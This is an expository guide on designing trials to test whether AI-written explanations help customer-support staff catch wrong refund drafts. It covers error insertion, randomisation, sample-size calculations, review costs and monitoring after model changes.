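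Repeat contacts are much easier to count, but their rate is too insensitive to show the benefit of an explanation. Customers made contact again within three days of 38% of chats in Ni and colleagues' experiment, and within seven days of 43% in Wang and colleagues'. If 4% of drafts are wrong and explanations help workers catch an extra 10% of those, the explanations change the result of 0.4% of conversations. Even if all of those customers would otherwise have come back, the repeat-contact rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. That is about the margin of error for this rate in Ni and colleagues' experiment, which had 5,940 workers and 2.56 million chats. A company should use repeat contacts mainly to check for unexpected harm.

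Upheld complaints are even rarer and arrive late. They also miss errors in the customer's favour, since few people complain about a refund they should not have received.

A company should measure handling time from when a draft appears to when the worker replies, because total chat length varies too much to reveal a small delay. Chats in Ni and colleagues' experiment lasted 466 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 447, so detecting a six-second rise in total length would take about 87,000 conversations per group, even if all workers were alike. The time from draft to reply should vary much less. Workers in the same experiment took about six to eight seconds to decide what to do with a suggestion, so an explanation that took six seconds to read would roughly double that time. The delay also depends on format. In *Less or More* (2025), a test of AI recommendations on very small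 devices, explanations slowed people down, but structured ones did so less than unstructured ones.

A company should not judge explanations by user satisfaction alone, because most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

A company should also log whether workers open the order record and the policy. In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check. Their acceptance of the AI's advice did not change significantly, so acceptance rates alone would not have revealed this effect.

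### Replaying past cases

The company can start with closed cases, since testing on them puts no customer at risk. It runs the current assistant on perhaps 500 of them, using a test copy of the refund tool, and experienced staff decide which drafts are wrong. If 20 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2.5% and 6%, which is precise enough to plan the later stages.

For each wrong draft, staff also note whether the available records would have revealed the error, which gives a rough theoretic value. Several support workers then judge the same drafts without explanations to show how much room for improvement remains. The engineer can also run the technical faithfulness tests on these cases and drop any explanation that fails before staff see it.

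### Testing with known errors

Five hundred drafts with 20 errors are too few to compare two displays, so the company has to add more errors on purpose. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows one way. A model inserted errors of set types and severities into scientific papers, a program checked each edit, and the model tried again if the edit failed the check. The researchers spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper so that no copy had an implausible number. They caution that their error types may not match those that occur naturally.

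It is better to create the wrong draft by changing the assistant's input, for example by supplying last year's policy or the wrong order date, than by editing the finished draft. The assistant then writes both the wrong draft and its explanation. If someone instead changes "refund" to "no refund" in the finished draft, the explanation will contradict the decision, and workers may catch the error for that reason alone. The worker's screen should still have the correct records, as it normally would.

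Suppose 80 workers each judge 100 drafts, 10 of which are wrong, and see explanations for half of the drafts. This gives 400 judgments of wrong drafts with explanations and 400 without. At 45 seconds per draft, each worker needs 75 minutes, and the test costs $3,000 in wages at $30 an hour.

This is also the best place to use a placebo, a display that looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and the real highlights raised it by 10, with overlapping margins of error. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as closer reading. A company could highlight random sentences of the policy and see whether its real explanation does better. In live service, random highlights might mislead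 a worker about a real refund.

Catch rates from such a test will probably be too high. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets that were sometimes absent. They missed 7% of the targets when half the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A worker who expects 10 errors in 100 drafts is likely to look harder than one who expects 4. The difference between the test's two conditions is more useful than either catch rate, although it could also change when errors are rarer.

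### Inserting errors into live work

Airports go further and insert known threats into real work, using software that projects images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of these images. Professional screeners rated 34% of the images as showing an artefact or an unrealistic scene. They gave this rating to 65% of the images when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but to 8% when it used a bag. People may learn to spot the artefacts instead of the threats, and support workers could similarly learn to spot the style of inserted errors if it were recognisable.

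Inserted errors also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained the letter, the students found more of the letters in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. If a retailer inserts only wrong dates, its staff may get better at catching wrong dates but no better at noticing an outdated policy.

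This could be a reason to make inserting errors a permanent part of training. In a trial, both groups need the same inserted errors, and the company should report real errors separately.

Customers must never receive an inserted error. If a worker accepts one, the software has to hold the message, tell the worker that it was a test and supply the correct draft. The customer still waits longer, and a software fault could send them a false refusal. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not which drafts are tests. For most companies, it is safer to run these tests on closed cases.

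### Who should see what

In a randomised trial, chance decides which workers see explanations, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Both groups must receive the same drafts, one with explanations and one without. The two Alibaba experiments did not make this comparison, but *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) did in a factory setting. Workers made 9,600 assessments using either an AI prediction alone or one with a heat map.

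Explanations written for customers need the same design, but the company should assign customers rather than workers to groups, so that each customer receives the same version on every contact. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) did this with 30,973 job seekers, randomly assigning them to groups that received recommended vacancies with no further information, with personal scores, or with one of two explanations.

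To test explanations shown to staff, a company can assign each worker to one group, either with explanations or without. Choosing at random for each conversation would remove differences between workers, but a worker who has seen 50 explanations that cite the loyalty clause will still remember it when no explanation is shown. *Can AI Help Remote Workers?*, the public registration of a trial with 500 call-centre employees, assigns them by whether their employee number is odd or even. A random draw would be safer, in case the numbers follow some pattern.

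Workers also talk to one another. If someone in the explanation group tells colleagues in the other group that the assistant keeps using last year's policy, those colleagues will catch more errors too, and the measured effect will shrink. This matters less when people work alone at home, as most of Taobao's support workers did. In a shared office, the company should assign whole teams to one group or the other, which requires a larger trial.

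Changing how some chats are handled can also affect the others. Wang and colleagues found that when an AI agent took over some of a worker's chats, the worker's remaining chats became 1.8% shorter and customers rated them 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale. A company should therefore measure outcomes across all conversations, including those without an explanation.

### How many conversations

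Suppose workers catch 50% of wrong drafts and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of wrong drafts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 wrong drafts. If 4% of drafts are wrong, each group needs about 9,600 conversations. Detecting a rise to 55% would take four times as many.

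This formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but a careless worker misses many errors and a careful one misses few. To allow for this, the company multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong drafts each worker sees and ρ is the correlation between one worker's judgments. With 20 wrong drafts per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 750 wrong drafts, or nearly 19,000 conversations.

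| Wrong drafts per worker | Conversations per worker | Factor | Workers per group | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 1.45 | 56 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.95 | 38 | 19,000 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2.95 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 5.95 | 23 | 57,500 |

Adding workers helps more than adding weeks. However long the trial lasts, it needs about 20 workers in each group. If the company assigns whole teams of ten, each team sees 200 wrong drafts, and even a correlation of 0.02 within teams multiplies the required sample by about five. The company can recover some precision by comparing each worker's catch rate before and during the trial. Both Alibaba experiments made similar before-and-after comparisons.

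### When nobody knows which drafts are wrong

In live service, nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong, so experienced reviewers have to find the errors. They should read a random sample of drafts from both groups, without knowing which group a draft came from or what the worker did with it. The sample should include drafts that workers accepted, because reviewers who read only the rejected ones would miss every error that workers let through.

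Even careful reviewers can distort the result because errors are so rare. If 400 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers find all 400 but also mislabel 2% of the 9,600 right ones, they add 192 false errors. Workers will have correctly accepted nearly all of those 192 drafts, so a real rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors they catch will look like a rise from 34% to 41%. A second reviewer should check every draft that the first one calls wrong.

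Reviewing conversations can cost more than the rest of the trial. At three minutes each, reading about 37,500 conversations takes 1,875 hours, or about $56,000 at $30 an hour. To reduce the cost, a program can flag the 10% of drafts that seem most likely to be wrong before any worker sees them. Reviewers then read all the flagged drafts and a random 10% of the rest, giving each unflagged draft they read a weight of ten. This cuts the reading to about a fifth, but the weighting makes the result less precise, so the trial needs more conversations.

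Ni and colleagues used an easier but rougher check, comparing the type of problem in the AI's suggestion with the type the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Workers used 22.8% of suggestions when the two matched and 19.1% when they did not, so their choices were only slightly better than chance. The check misses errors in suggestions that have the right problem type, such as one that refuses a refund request under an outdated limit.

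### Learning, novelty and optional explanations

Workers' behaviour may change after the first week, either because they learn which explanations to doubt or because they stop reading them. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, use of the assistant rose over four weeks. Workers sent a suggestion unchanged in a growing share of chats, while the share in which they edited one stayed about the same. A trial of a few days would not have shown these trends.

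Four weeks is a reasonable minimum for the trial. At 30 conversations a day, that gives each worker the roughly 500 conversations the calculation requires. The company should analyze each week separately and give most weight to the last two. The trial should also include busy periods. When Alibaba later surveyed its workers, 67% said they tended to follow the assistant's suggestions at peak hours, compared with 9% when the workload was light.

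If workers must click a button to see the explanation, the analysis should compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not. Workers who click may be more careful than those who don't, so comparing those two groups could mistake the effect of that care for an effect of the explanation. But the effect of offering an explanation is smaller than the effect of reading it. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.04 points on average, while using it raised them by an estimated 0.18.

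The company should also decide in advance to analyze the results of its strongest workers separately. Among the best-rated fifth of workers in that experiment, using the assistant raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that these workers spent more time in other chats and lost track of the conversation. Showing workers an explanation in an extra panel of text could conceivably also make them lose track.

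### Does the explanation pay?

Suppose the trial finds that explanations add six seconds to each conversation and raise the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. Over 10,000 conversations, the extra time comes to about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour. Those conversations contain 400 wrong drafts, so workers catch 40 more errors. The explanation pays for itself if an error costs more than $500 / 40, or $12.50. In general,

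break-even cost of an error = cost of the extra time per conversation / (share of drafts that are wrong × rise in the catch rate)

The share of wrong drafts matters as much as the effect of the explanation. If the assistant improved until only 1% of its drafts were wrong, the same explanation would save money only if an error cost more than $50. The company might then show explanations only for large refunds.

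At $20 per error, the explanation saves $800 and costs $500. If it also made workers overturn 96 more correct decisions at a cost of $2 each, the gain would fall from $300 to $108. The cost of an error should include what the customer loses. Otherwise, the calculation will favour wrong refusals, because they save the company money whenever the customer gives up.

The trial also has to pay for itself. At a gain of $300 per 10,000 conversations, a company needs almost 1.9 million conversations to recover the $56,000 cost of reviewing. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats during Ni and colleagues' experiment, so it would recover that cost in less than a week. A retailer with 600 conversations a day would need more than eight years. A business of that size should probably stop after the $3,000 test with known errors, unless its mistakes cost much more than assumed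 here.

### Monitoring after a model change

A trial result applies to the model that wrote the drafts and explanations. A new model may make different mistakes even if its overall accuracy is the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

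Whenever the company changes the model, instructions or search system, it should rerun the closed cases and the faithfulness tests before staff see the new drafts. If the error rate or the type of error has changed noticeably, it should also repeat the test with known errors. If the policy changes, the company needs new correct answers for the old cases.

Automatic checks are good at finding problems that someone has already seen. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a working AI system every day for known failures that look plausible. Past incidents of this kind had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In an offline test, the program caught none of four incidents that had been left out of its design. People who looked at the system from a user's point of view had discovered about 70% of the earlier incidents.

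Reviewers therefore need to keep reading a random sample of the drafts that workers accept. If workers catch 60% of errors, about 1.7% of accepted drafts are wrong, so a monthly sample of 300 would contain about five wrong drafts. If the company investigated whenever reviewers found ten or more, it would notice a doubling of the error rate only about half the time. With a sample of 1,000 and a threshold of 25, it would notice a doubling more than nine times out of ten.

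More errors in this sample could mean that the new model makes more mistakes or that workers have stopped checking. To tell these apart, reviewers also need a random sample of all drafts, including those that workers rejected. To see whether the explanations still help, the company could hide them from a small group of workers, a different group each month, and compare their results with those of other workers.
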